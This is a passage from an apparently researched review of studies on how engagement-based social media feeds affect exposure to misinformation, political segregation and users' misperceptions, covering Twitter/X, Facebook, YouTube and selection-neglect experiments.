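| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger that the author expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side after reading | −0.17 |
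| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The last row is some evidence against the view that the engagement-based feed simply gives people what they want. Users preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed, although Twitter's own tests had found that the engagement-based feed kept people on the platform longer.

The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the researchers asked how they felt after each tweet, not whether the feeling lasted. Other audits had broadly similar results. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites Bouchaud and colleagues, who found that the platform's ranking favoured emotionally charged and toxic posts, and later work that found the ranking amplified low-credibility content.

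Milli and colleagues did not investigate whose engagement had raised the angry tweets in the ranking. Because Twitter's ranking was personalized, a user who stopped to read angry tweets would get more of them even if nobody else stopped to read them. The results fit both the theory that a few very active people skew the feed for everyone and the theory that each person's impulsive reactions skew their own feed.

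The 2026 study by Epstein and colleagues gives more evidence for the second explanation. They surveyed 715 American X users in September and October 2024 about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring for others and concern for nature. They then used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from the accounts each user followed, and checked which posts were more likely to appear in the user's For You feed.

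The researchers used a correlation to measure how closely the values in posts matched users' own. It is 1 if the two rankings of values are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Posts from followed accounts matched users' values fairly well, at 0.30. But the correlation was −0.15 for the values that X's ranking amplified, so the ranking tended to favour posts that fitted users' values less well.

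| Users' own values compared with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values that X's ranking amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a replication, the figure for amplified values was −0.20 for Democrats and slightly positive for Republicans, at 0.04.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People like and repost what fits their values but also reply to posts that offend them, and X gives replies a lot of weight. A predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like in the code X published in 2023, and it counts ten times as much in the August 2026 code. People who argue with posts they dislike may therefore see more of them and keep replying.

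The researchers did not test this loop causally, and they had little data on replies, which made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, or what would be about 65 replies. The study also measured values rather than anger, although Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarized it as showing that the algorithm "mistakes outrage for interest". X may also have changed since 2024. Its former head of product said that recommendations of provocative posts had since fallen tenfold, according to IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送"煽动愤怒情绪"的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026), a Chinese report based on Engadget's coverage.

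If the explanation is right, the model by Germano and colleagues leaves out an important way for posts to rise in the ranking. Users in the model endorse only what they agree with, so an extreme post rises through its supporters' enthusiasm. On X, replies from opponents, including moderates, can also raise it.

One result does fit the idea that the most engaged users affect everyone's feed. Epstein and colleagues looked at the total likes, reposts and replies that posts received from all X users. The values in the posts with the most engagement matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. The users who produce most of the engagement on X therefore seem to hold values closer to Republicans', and users of both parties see feeds whose ranking was trained on that engagement.

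### What people learn to post

Users can see which of their posts do well. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people learn from this which kinds of posts spread, and that their own posts gradually change as a result. The platform then affects what people post as well as what they see.

This would make the problem harder to avoid. Suppose false stories spread better in the earlier pool of 60 true and 40 false ones, and a third of the people who wrote true stories switch to writing false ones. The pool now has 40 true stories and 60 false ones, so even a reader whose feed ignores popularity sees a true story only 40% of the time.

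The argument could also help explain why some experiments find that feeds have little effect on attitudes. Clementson points to the experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, which changed what people saw but had no measurable effect on several political attitudes over three months. When a platform changes the feeds of a small share of its users, people have little reason to change what they post. Users with the new feed and users with the old one still choose from the same supply of posts, so comparing the two groups cannot reveal an effect on that supply.

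Audits that compare algorithmic and chronological feeds may also underestimate the algorithm's full effect. Milli and colleagues note that people may have already learned to write what the algorithm favours, in which case their posts would appear in chronological feeds too.

Direct evidence that ranking changes what people write is harder to find, and neither the audits nor the experiments with ranked news measured this. D'Ignazi and colleagues cite research on how people adapt to feedback from other users, including a 2024 study by Schöll, Gallego and Le Mens of how politicians learn from citizens' reactions on Twitter. Clementson's argument requires that authors learn from reactions, but they would get reactions under any ranking. The argument also requires that engagement-based ranking changes which posts get the most reactions, and that authors change what they write as a result.

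The delay in the Italian survey results is equally consistent with a gradual change in what people post and a gradual change in readers' attitudes. Facebook's 2018 update could provide a better test, because it changed the ranking for almost all authors at once. Researchers could compare what the same pages posted on Facebook before and after January 2018 with what their owners posted elsewhere over the same period.

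## The view that users' own choices matter more than the ranking

Recommender systems choose what to show people based on their past behavior. Someone who follows three conservative commentators and reads most of their posts will see a lot of conservative commentary whether the feed is ordered by engagement or by time. On this view, a feed mostly reflects its user's choices, so changing the ranking should have little effect on what the user believes.

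The case for users' choices is strongest for false stories. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed behavioural research in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, and they call it a misperception that algorithms are largely responsible for exposure to problematic content. They report that most people see little false or inflammatory material, and that most of the exposure is among a narrow fringe who have strong reasons to look for it. That fringe would look for the same material under a different ranking.

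If this view is right, feeds should narrow mainly because of what users choose, and experiments that change the feed should barely change users' beliefs. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly on Facebook.

### Friends, ranking and clicks

*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) is the best-known attempt to separate the steps. The researchers, who worked at Facebook, studied 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles. Over six months to January 2015, they tracked 226,000 articles on politics, world affairs and other serious news, and recorded which each user's friends shared, which appeared on the user's screen and which the user clicked.

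The researchers classified each article by the average politics of the people who shared it. The table shows how much of the news at each step came from the other political side. The last two rows are approximate, calculated by applying the reductions the researchers reported to the figures for friends and treating every article as belonging to one side or the other.

| Articles | From the other side: liberal users | From the other side: conservative users |
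|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by the user's friends | 24% | 35% |
| Shown in the feed | 23% | 34% |
| Clicked | 21% | 30% |

Friends had the largest effect on how much users saw from the other political side, especially for liberals. Ranking then made articles from the other side 8% less likely to appear than like-minded ones for liberals, and 5% less likely for conservatives. Users' own clicks cut them by a further 6% for liberals and 17% for conservatives.

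Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limited exposure more than algorithms did. That holds clearly for conservatives, but for liberals the ranking removed slightly more than their clicks did. (The editor's summary in *Science* put the reductions at roughly 15% for ranking and 70% for clicks, which doesn't match the paper's own text.)

The method also leaves out part of what ranking does. The researchers adjusted the click figures for position bias, which isolates users' tastes, but the ranking decides an article's position. If the ranking shows an article from the other side but places it low in the feed, the clicks lost to that placement aren't counted as an effect of either ranking or choice.

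The sample was also unusual. *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (Bakshy, Adamic and Messing, 2015), the researchers' summary, reports that only 9% of American users stated their politics on their profiles. People who do so may be keener than others to read content from their own side.

A user's friend list may only partly reflect choice. Most Facebook friendships come from school, family and work, and family ties rarely depend on shared politics. Facebook also suggests friends, pages and groups, so its software has some influence on whose posts can reach a user.

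### Does ranking add to the separation?

González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, repeated the analysis on a much larger scale, with 208 million American users around the 2020 election. For each piece of political news, they compared the people who could have seen it through their friends, pages and groups with those who saw it and those who engaged with it.

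They measured segregation by comparing the audiences for the news that average conservatives and average liberals see. If 70% of the first audience is conservative and 35% of the second is, the segregation score is 0.35, which is about what they found for the news sites that users saw. The score was higher for the news users saw than for the news they could have seen, and higher still for the news they engaged with. They concluded that both the algorithm and users' behaviour added to the segregation.

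Messing, who had worked on the 2015 study, disputed the part about the algorithm in a letter to *Science*, printed with a reply as *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (Messing; González-Bailón and Lazer, 2023). He objected that scores for whole websites understate political segregation. If liberals read one page on YouTube and conservatives read another, the site's audience looks mixed even though the two groups have read different things. When the researchers used single pages, segregation was higher throughout, and Messing saw no meaningful difference in it before and after ranking.

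González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the total hides effects in opposite directions. Ranking increased segregation in news from friends and pages and among users with a strong interest in politics, but sharply reduced it in news from groups. By another measure, the share of news with an audience almost entirely on one side, ranking increased separation even for single pages.

Ranking changed who saw what, but its net effect on the separation between liberals and conservatives was small once the researchers counted individual pages. Neither side disputes that the news users could have seen was already heavily segregated. The data can't show how much earlier rankings contributed to that segregation by influencing which pages people came across and followed.

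### What "83% from the feed" means

A newer study seems at first to contradict this view. In *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on expert ratings and used it to score the political slant of about a million articles that some 100 American outlets published in 2019. They combined the scores with Facebook's counts of who saw and clicked each article.

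The articles that Republicans clicked were further to the right than the ones Democrats clicked, by 89% of the distance between the average New York Times article and the average Fox News one. Most of that gap was already present in the articles in their feeds. If everyone had clicked at random on what they saw, the gap would have been only 17% smaller.

This figure covers everything that determines a feed's content, including the user's friends, the pages they follow and the ranking. To estimate the share due to friends, Braghieri and colleagues calculated what people would see if Facebook showed them exactly what their friends shared. That feed would produce at least 60% of the gap in what users see.

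Multiplying the 60% by the 83% gives a rough split of the gap in clicks. Friends account for at least 50% of it, users' choices among the articles on their screens for 17%, and ranking and followed pages together for at most 33%. This is not a causal estimate, and the 60% and the 83% are based on different measures of users' politics. Still, by this split the study fits the view reasonably well, provided that having like-minded friends counts as a choice.

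Browsing records from a separate panel of Americans support the view more directly. Braghieri and colleagues compared news visits that began on social media with those that began on an outlet's own homepage, where no feed had selected the article. On a five-point scale of slant, the gap between Republicans and Democrats was 0.52 points for social media and 0.50 for homepages, so people sorted themselves into different news almost as much without a feed.

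Republicans and Democrats who visited homepages chose different outlets but read much the same articles within each, with a gap of 0.01 points. On social media, the two groups also read different articles from the same outlet, with a gap of 0.12 points, although this estimate is statistically weak.

### How deliberate the choices are

The view assumes that what people follow reflects what they want. Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025), in *Frictions in News Consumption*, tested this in a large field experiment on Facebook, using a simple interface that prompted users to actively choose which news to follow. The mix of outlets users followed became less partisan, stayed that way, and moved closer to their stated preferences. When the prompt came with information, the mix also became considerably more reliable.

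A prompt would have changed little if people's follows had already matched their wishes. Part of what looks like taste in a feed therefore comes from old habits, or from accounts people followed years ago and forgot about. This supports the view that users' choices matter, but not that a feed shows what its user would choose on reflection.

Ranking also affects which posts users see from the outlets they choose. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2020) randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to conservative or liberal outlets, and the offers substantially changed which news sites they visited. But when people subscribed to outlets from both sides, Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show them posts from the side they disagreed with.

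### YouTube and Google Search

On Facebook, it is hard to know what a user would have seen without the recommender system. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues addressed this problem on YouTube by using automated accounts. Each account first watched the videos a real person had watched. Some accounts then kept following that person's actual choices, while others clicked only on YouTube's recommendations.

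On average, the accounts that followed the recommendations watched less partisan material than the real people had. The difference was largest for people who watched a lot of it. When an account with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video lost their partisan lean within about 30 videos, though YouTube's homepage adapted more slowly. The results apply to YouTube after its 2019 algorithm change and concern partisanship, not accuracy.

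For *Users choose to engage with more partisan news* (2023), a study of Google Search, Robertson, Green and colleagues recorded the search results that volunteers saw and the links they followed during the 2018 and 2020 US elections. The volunteers clicked on news more partisan and less reliable than the results Google had shown them. In the browsing panel that Braghieri and colleagues used, the gap between Republicans and Democrats was only 0.10 points for visits that began on a search engine, about a fifth of the gap for social media.

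This view fits search engines well, because users type what they want to know. Someone who searches for evidence of a stolen election has made the most important choice before any ranking takes place. A feed has no such query, so its recommender system has more influence over which subjects users see.

### The 2020 election experiments

Even if ranking has some effect on what people see, it may have little effect on what they think. Meta and a team of outside academics tested this by changing the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users for three months around the 2020 US presidential election. They surveyed the participants before and after.

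In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. Another experiment removed all reshared posts. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) moved posts from friends, pages and groups on the user's own political side further down the feed.

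The table shows what changed on Facebook. It draws on the study by Nyhan and colleagues, Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), and the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. "Untrustworthy" sources are those that had repeatedly posted misinformation.

| Feed | Posts from the user's own side | Posts from the other side | Posts from untrustworthy sources |
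|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.7% | 20.7% | – |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | up by more than two-thirds |
| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% | down by 31% |
| Fewer like-minded sources | 36.2% | 27.9% | down by 28% |

Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw about half as much uncivil content on Facebook. But they were no less polarized than the control group, on the issues or in their feelings about the other party. They knew as much about the election and recent news, and were as likely to vote.

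The experiment also helps with the dispute about segregation, in which both camps cite it. With either feed, users saw about 2.6 posts from their own political side for every post from the other, so ranking hardly changed the balance. It mostly replaced posts from politically mixed sources with posts from both political sides.

Removing reshares cut political news in the feed by more than half. According to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, polarization and other political attitudes did not change significantly, but participants knew less about the news. This is a small point in favour of popularity ranking, since people evidently learn something from reshared posts. It is also an exception to the claim that changing the feed has no effect.

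In an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues with 23,377 users, people in the control group saw an average of 267 posts a day, 143 of them from their own political side. People with the changed feed saw an average of 255, with 92 from their own side. The changed feed had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes and beliefs, including ideological extremity, feelings about the other party and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. They also found no significant effect in any of 272 subgroup tests.

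The participants also partly undid the change. They saw fewer posts from their own side but were more likely to engage with the ones they saw, and less likely to engage with posts from the other side. A recommender system that learns from engagement would respond by showing them more like-minded posts again.

In July 2026, the team published another experiment from the same period, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026). They cut what participants saw from untrustworthy sources by about 70% and found no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had seen a lot of this content. According to a UTS commentary on the study, *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), such sources supplied 1.1% of what the median American Facebook user saw, and 23% of accounts received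 nearly 80% of the content from these sources. This fits Budak and colleagues' description of a fringe, although 23% of accounts represents 53 million people.

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political ads for six weeks also had no detectable effect on knowledge or polarization. Only the most drastic intervention in the project, leaving Facebook altogether for six weeks before the election, clearly affected factual beliefs. People who left knew less about current events but became better at telling true claims from false ones, and they believed three false claims slightly less.

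### Objections to the experiments

The experiments lasted three months, and many participants had used Facebook for years. Nyhan and colleagues accept that their design can't capture effects that had built up before the experiments began. They looked for a larger effect among people who had joined more recently and found none, which is somewhat reassuring. They also note that showing people fewer like-minded posts may not be the reverse of showing them more. Researchers who later ran an experiment on X suspected that a feed algorithm's initial effects persist after it is switched off, in which case an experiment that switches it off would not detect them.

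A more basic problem is that almost everyone else's feed stayed the same. About half of the 23,377 participants in the like-minded experiment had a changed feed, or one in 20,000 American Facebook accounts. Their endorsements were far too few to affect which posts became popular, and their friends still chose what to share from ordinary feeds. If popular falsehoods sustain themselves as Dasaratha and He's model implies, they do so through millions of users, and an experiment on so few of them does not interrupt that process. Clementson's argument about what authors learn to post raises the same difficulty.

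The experiments therefore show what one person gains from a different feed while the platform stays as it is, but they show little about what would happen if the platform changed the ranking for everybody. Facebook did that in 2018, and the surveys from Italy and the United States that Germano and colleagues analysed suggest that people's politics then became more extreme.

The third objection is that the control group, which kept the normal feed, saw a smaller share of untrustworthy content than usual. From around early November 2020, Meta introduced 63 emergency measures to reduce the spread of falsehoods during the election. According to UTS, a re-analysis of one of the companion studies estimated that these measures cut the share of untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by about 24%.

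This matters most for the finding that the chronological feed contained over two-thirds more untrustworthy content than the ranked one. Without a 24% cut, the ranked feed would have contained about 1.3 times as much untrustworthy content as it did. If the measures didn't affect the chronological feed, it would still have contained at least a quarter more than a ranked feed without them. On these numbers, the objection makes the ranked feed's advantage much smaller but doesn't reverse it.

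It is harder to say what the emergency measures imply for beliefs. They made the difference between the two feeds unusual, but this would hide an effect on beliefs only if that difference produced the effect. A better explanation for the null results is that some of the experiments changed only a small part of what people saw. Political content made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw, and removing untrustworthy sources took away about three of the 250 posts a user viewed each day. People also got news from television, friends and the rest of the internet during one of the most heavily covered elections in American history.

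Meta's involvement has also drawn criticism. The academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the papers, but Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, wrote that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected their independence. Iyer notes that Wagner nevertheless called the studies rigorous and carefully checked. The results look trustworthy for the questions the team asked, which did not include what would happen if the ranking changed for a whole region.

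### Time on social media and telling true claims from false ones

If feeds mislead people a great deal, heavy users should be worse than others at telling true claims from false ones. Garrett (2019), in *Social media's contribution to political misperceptions in U.S. Presidential elections*, looked for this in surveys that the same Americans answered three times per election. In 2012, people who used social media for political information became slightly more likely to believe falsehoods about Barack Obama, especially if they were strong partisans. He found no overall effect on beliefs about campaign issues in 2016.

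Garrett also worked on a stronger test, *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Li, Bond and colleagues, 2026), which combined repeated surveys with software that recorded what participants did on their phones, tablets and computers. One panel covered the 2020 election, with five surveys and usable tracking data for 624 people. The other covered the pandemic from December 2020 to June 2021, with seven surveys and 1,010 people.

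Before each survey, the researchers picked true and false stories that had recently drawn a lot of engagement on social media. Participants rated a statement from each story on a six-point scale from "definitely true" to "definitely false". The researchers converted the ratings into a score, where 0.5 means doing no better than chance and 1 means sorting every statement correctly. The average score was about 0.75.

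They then checked whether scores fell when people spent more time on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram while the stories were circulating. They compared each person with themselves at different times, which removes the influence of stable traits such as education. More use was not associated with a significantly lower score on any of the four platforms, even among people who called the platform their most important source of news. People who said they used YouTube more did slightly better in both panels, as did those who said they used Twitter more in the pandemic panel. Neither association appeared in the tracking data.

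This is good evidence that an extra hour a day on Facebook doesn't make most people noticeably worse at recognizing false claims within weeks, because a study like this should have found such an effect.

Li and colleagues' comparison of heavier and lighter use can't separate the effect of the ranking from that of the platform, because it counts an hour with a chronological feed the same as an hour with an engagement-based one. It also measures time, not which posts people saw, so a false story and a friend's holiday photographs count equally. A belief someone formed in August and kept would not weaken in October just because they used Facebook less that month. And if a false story becomes popular enough online to reach television and family conversations, people who rarely open a feed may believe it too, and that effect will not show up in the comparison.

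Averaging over many claims could also hide the kind of error that Dasaratha and He predict, in which most users are wrong about the same questions, because the platform's users could still score well on average.

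## Whether people allow for the way a feed selects

How badly a skewed feed misleads people depends partly on whether they discount popular posts or take what is popular for what is typical.

Whether readers allow for the way a feed selects posts affects all four views. Popularity ranking pools knowledge less well if readers treat ten thousand endorsements as ten thousand separate judgements when many of the endorsers were following one another. The most engaged users have more influence if readers mistake them for the average user. If readers already discount what they see, the ranking matters less, which could explain why the 2020 election experiments barely changed attitudes. Dasaratha and He proved that popular falsehoods can survive even when users make the best possible correction, so failing to correct would add to an existing problem.

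### What a correction involves

Suppose a feed shows ten posts about a plan to close a street to cars. Eight oppose it, with 40 endorsements each, and two support it, with 10 each. A reader who assumes the feed is typical will conclude that 80% of all posts about the plan oppose it, and perhaps that 80% of people do.

If the platform picks posts purely in proportion to endorsements, the reader can correct for this as in the earlier pool of a hundred stories, by dividing the number of posts seen from each side by that side's endorsements per post. That gives 8/40 = 0.2 for the opponents and 2/10 = 0.2 for the supporters, so the pool the posts came from is evenly split.

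A reader who also wants to know what people think has to allow for some people posting more than others. If opponents write four posts each and supporters write one, dividing again by posts per author gives 0.2/4 = 0.05 for opponents and 0.2/1 = 0.2 for supporters, so only one author in five opposes the plan.

The first step depends on the virality weight λ. If a fraction *a* of the posts in the pool oppose the plan, their expected share of the feed is

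*λ × 40a / (40a + 10(1 − a)) + (1 − λ) × a*

Setting this to 80% and solving for *a* gives a different answer for each λ:

| Virality weight (λ) | Posts in the pool that oppose the plan | Authors who oppose the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 37% |
| 1 | 50% | 20% |

To correct for a feed's selection, a reader needs to know how the platform picks posts, how many endorsements each post has and how much each author writes. Most platforms show only the endorsements. Even a reader who corrected perfectly would learn nothing about people who never post, and ten posts are too few for a precise estimate.

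### Experiments on selection neglect

Few people could do this calculation for a real feed, but they might still make a rough allowance. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested whether people do so when the selection rule is simple and they know it. His participants, at the University of Bonn, went through these steps:

- A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. The participant's task was to estimate their average.
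- The participant saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100.
- The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess. If there were fewer than three, it added others to make three.
- The participant estimated the average, and earned more for a more accurate answer.

Everyone first had to pass a quiz on the rules. A control group followed the same steps but also saw a stand-in for each hidden number: 70 if the number was below 100 and 130 if it was above. Both groups therefore had the same information, but only the control group had all of it on the screen.

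In one task, the numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90. A participant who saw 150 first and guessed "above" would then see 110, 150 and 110. The four visible numbers average 130. But the two hidden numbers must be below 100, so they are 70 on average, and the best estimate is (520 + 2 × 70) / 6 = 110. The median estimate was 110 in the control group and 120 in the group with hidden numbers.

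Enke scored each estimate on a scale where 0 is a full correction and 1 is the plain average of the visible numbers. When some numbers were hidden, the mean score was 0.49. Across three versions of the task with 224 participants, 150 did not come close to a full correction, and 51 of those gave almost exactly the plain average of the visible numbers. Only about half the participants used a consistent method, and 87% of those corrected either fully or not at all.

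The hidden numbers didn't seem to come to participants' minds. Arithmetic was a smaller obstacle, since almost 80% answered correctly when Enke asked directly what numbers above or below 100 would average. A one-line hint to pay attention to the hidden numbers cut the mean score from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10. Simpler numbers also helped, as did drawing two numbers instead of six, even though the correction was no easier. But even after feedback on six practice tasks, in which they learned the right answers, people made the same mistake.

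Earlier experiments by Enke, with 15 numbers instead of six, had similar results. In those, participants could also see the estimates of two other people and revise their own, but most did not. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong selection neglect in an investment game in which people learn from other players' outcomes. The error was worse when the other players were more sophisticated. This may be because skilled investors avoid bad projects, which makes the outcomes people see unusually good.

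Correcting for selection is harder in a feed than in either experiment, because users don't know the selection rule and never find out what they missed. Enke's results therefore probably understate how often people fail to correct for a feed. But the computer in his experiment selected numbers that agreed with the participant's own guess, which resembles personalization more than popularity ranking. His participants also had no other information, while a person who reads about a street closure may know the street.

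### How a small misjudgement drives people apart

Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti (2023) show in *Learning from Shared News* that partly correcting for selection may not be enough, even for someone who reads a lot. In their model, people receive first-hand information of equal quantity and quality and can share it with friends. Some friends, possibly only a few, share selectively. Everyone knows this and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, but they slightly misjudge how their friends share. If the information is poor enough, their beliefs diverge, and if there is also a great deal of it, they can end up at opposite extremes.

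For example, suppose 51% of stories support the right answer to a question. In each round, a reader's friend has a 50% chance of finding a story. She favors the wrong answer, so she shares the story if it supports that answer and otherwise says nothing. The reader knows all this, except that he thinks her chance of finding a story is 45%.

The reader can judge her side by how often she shares. He would expect a story in 45% × 49% = 22.1% of rounds if her side were wrong, and in 45% × 51% = 23.0% if it were right. She actually shares in 50% × 49% = 24.5%, which is closer to the second figure, so he concludes that her side is right. If he also finds his own stories in half the rounds, they favor the other side, but too weakly to outweigh hers. After 10,000 rounds, he typically favors the wrong answer by more than 500 to 1. Another reader who makes the same mistake about a friend on the right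 side becomes even more certain of the right answer.

The problem disappears if enough stories support the right answer. If 60% did, he would expect her to share in 18% of rounds if she were wrong and 27% if she were right. She would actually share in 20%, close to the 18%, so he would correctly conclude that she was wrong. A reader who was unsure about the 45% figure would also do better, because he would learn little from her and rely on his own stories.

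In Bowen and colleagues' model, people move apart even without biased media or fake news, so removing both would not be enough to prevent it. Having more friends can make the divide worse, while news aggregators can limit it. Each person in this model follows their own friends, whereas in Dasaratha and He's model everyone converges on one wrong answer.

The model is about friends who choose what to share, but readers could make the same mistake about a platform that ranks posts if they underestimate how many posts it had to choose from. Twenty posts on one side look like strong evidence if the platform chose them from thirty, but like almost none if it chose them from thirty thousand. Enke's experiments suggest that real misjudgements are often much larger than the five percentage points in the example.

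### What people believe about other users

If people neglect selection, they should overestimate whatever their feeds overrepresent. The clearest field evidence concerns what they believe about one another.

Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, asked 1,090 people in three studies to estimate figures that other researchers had calculated from platform data. The table gives the participants' mean answers. The Reddit figures cover an 18-month period.

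| Group | True share | Perceived share |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit accounts that posted a severely toxic comment | 3.1% | 41% |
| Facebook users who shared false news | 8.5% | 47% |
| Facebook users who shared ten or more false articles | under 0.5% | 37% |

The size of the first error depends on what counts as toxic. The 3.1% is based on comments that, according to Google's software, nine in ten people would find severely toxic. If the threshold were five in ten, the true share would be 33%, and the overestimate would shrink from 38 percentage points to 8. However, participants in the second study could identify which comments met the stricter definition, and all but eight of the 185 still overestimated how many accounts had posted one.

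Accounts that had posted toxic comments produced 33% of all Reddit content. Participants in the first study estimated 38%, and Lee and colleagues suggest that people see roughly the amount of toxic content they expect but attribute it to too many users. In the street example, this would mean skipping the second division, from posts to authors. But the same participants also thought that 38% of accounts had posted toxic comments. They may have assumed that these accounts write as much as other accounts, in which case their estimate was close to the true 33% by coincidence.

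Lee and colleagues did not test ranking, and one of their results suggests that feeds may not be the main cause. People who spent more time on Reddit, or on social media generally, were no more or less accurate. The researchers mention other explanations, including negative news coverage of social media and a general tendency to overestimate small groups.

In an experiment with 611 people, correcting the mistake with the true figures made people feel better, see less moral decline in the country and judge more accurately how little others want harmful content. It did not make them less cynical or more trusting in general.

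People also misread individual posts. In a 2023 study led by the psychologist William Brady, researchers asked people who had just tweeted about American politics how outraged they were, then asked 650 others to judge this from the tweets. The observers saw more outrage than the tweeters reported, but judged happiness more accurately, according to Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think* (2023). Brady acknowledged in an article carried by Nordot, a news platform, that the study could not fully separate observers' bias from the possibility that tweeters expressed more outrage than they felt.

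Brady's team then showed people artificial feeds with either more outraged or more neutral political tweets. Those who saw the outraged feed thought the average Twitter user was more outraged, basing this judgment on a few extreme tweets. They also found new outraged posts more acceptable. *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"* (Carriere, 2026) reproduced all the reported effects after correcting an error that had duplicated some of the data. The effect of the feed on perceived outrage was large, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.09 to 2.51.

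This experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of selection, because the researchers controlled which tweets people saw. It shows that people generalize from a feed to a whole platform, but not that they would ignore a selection rule if they knew it. Someone with no other information has good reason to treat the feed as evidence about the platform.

### The majority illusion

A rare opinion can look common even without ranking. *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks* (Lerman, Yan and Wu, 2015) describes networks in which many people see a trait in most of their contacts although few people in the network have it. This happens when well-connected people are more likely to have the trait.

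On a platform where users follow accounts, the share of followed accounts that have a trait, counting an account once for each follower, is

*true share × average followers of accounts with the trait / average followers of all accounts*

If 5% of accounts hold an opinion and each have ten times as many followers as the others, they make up 34% of the accounts people follow. In simulated networks where 5% of members had a trait, Lerman and colleagues found that 60–80% of members could see it in most of their contacts. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) gives an example from a karate club with 34 members. If a particular eight members held an unpopular belief, 24 of the other 26 would find that at least half their friends held it.

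The researchers chose who had the trait in these cases, so the cases show what is possible. *Friendship Paradox Biases Perceptions in Directed Networks* (Alipourfard, Nettasinghe and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect in Twitter data from 2014. In that data, 3.1% of users had used the hashtag #ferguson, which referred to protests over a police shooting, but on average 12.1% of the accounts a user followed had used it. Of the 1,153 popular hashtags studied, 865 were overrepresented in this way, while others, such as #oscars, were underrepresented.

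The 12.1% describes only what users could see, because that study did not record what they believed. The calculation also uses only who follows whom, so a chronological feed would have the same bias.

None of these field studies isolates the effect of ranking. Lee and colleagues compare beliefs with platform totals, and a small number of very active accounts would distort that comparison under any ranking. The majority illusion comes from the structure of the network. Ranking by engagement could add to both distortions, but these studies can't show by how much.

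### How well people understand feeds

People can't correct for a feed unless they know that it selects what they see. Chung (2026), in *Confident kids, cautious elders*, surveyed 1,205 American adults about how algorithms filter and personalize content. She asked them to rate their own understanding, then measured what they knew. Younger people rated their understanding significantly higher than older people rated theirs, but actual awareness was about the same at every age.

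People who used more platforms daily tended to overestimate their understanding by more. Chung suggests that they mistake familiarity for knowledge, though a single survey cannot show that heavy use causes overconfidence. The pattern fits Enke's finding that practice did not eliminate selection neglect. The people who see the most ranked content may therefore be the least likely to think they need to correct for it.

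Distrust of algorithms doesn't seem to make people careful either. The University of Florida's *New study suggests that perceptions of trust may be shaped* (2026) describes research on people who expect important news to reach them without their looking for it. They trusted news editors more than friends or algorithms, but they were more likely than other people to engage with the news they saw and less likely to scrutinize it first.

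Neither survey measured whether people adjust their conclusions. Someone can know that TikTok tracks viewing time and still assume that most people agree with the videos it shows.

The evidence that people fail to allow for the way a feed selects is stronger for beliefs about other people than for beliefs about facts. The surveys and tracking data in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* showed no significant link between heavier use and being worse at telling true claims from false ones. One possible reason is that readers can judge a claim by its source, its plausibility and what they hear elsewhere, but may have to judge how common an opinion is mostly by how often they see it.

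### What would settle the question

An experiment could combine Enke's method with real posts. Researchers would assemble a pool of posts whose contents they knew and show each participant a sample, either random or weighted by popularity. They would tell half of each group how they had selected the posts. Participants would estimate how many posts in the pool, and how many of the people who wrote them, took each side, and then judge which side was right. If participants who knew the selection rule corrected for it and the others did not, the main problem would be that platforms hide how they select posts. If neither the informed nor the uninformed participants corrected for it, explaining the rule would not be enough.

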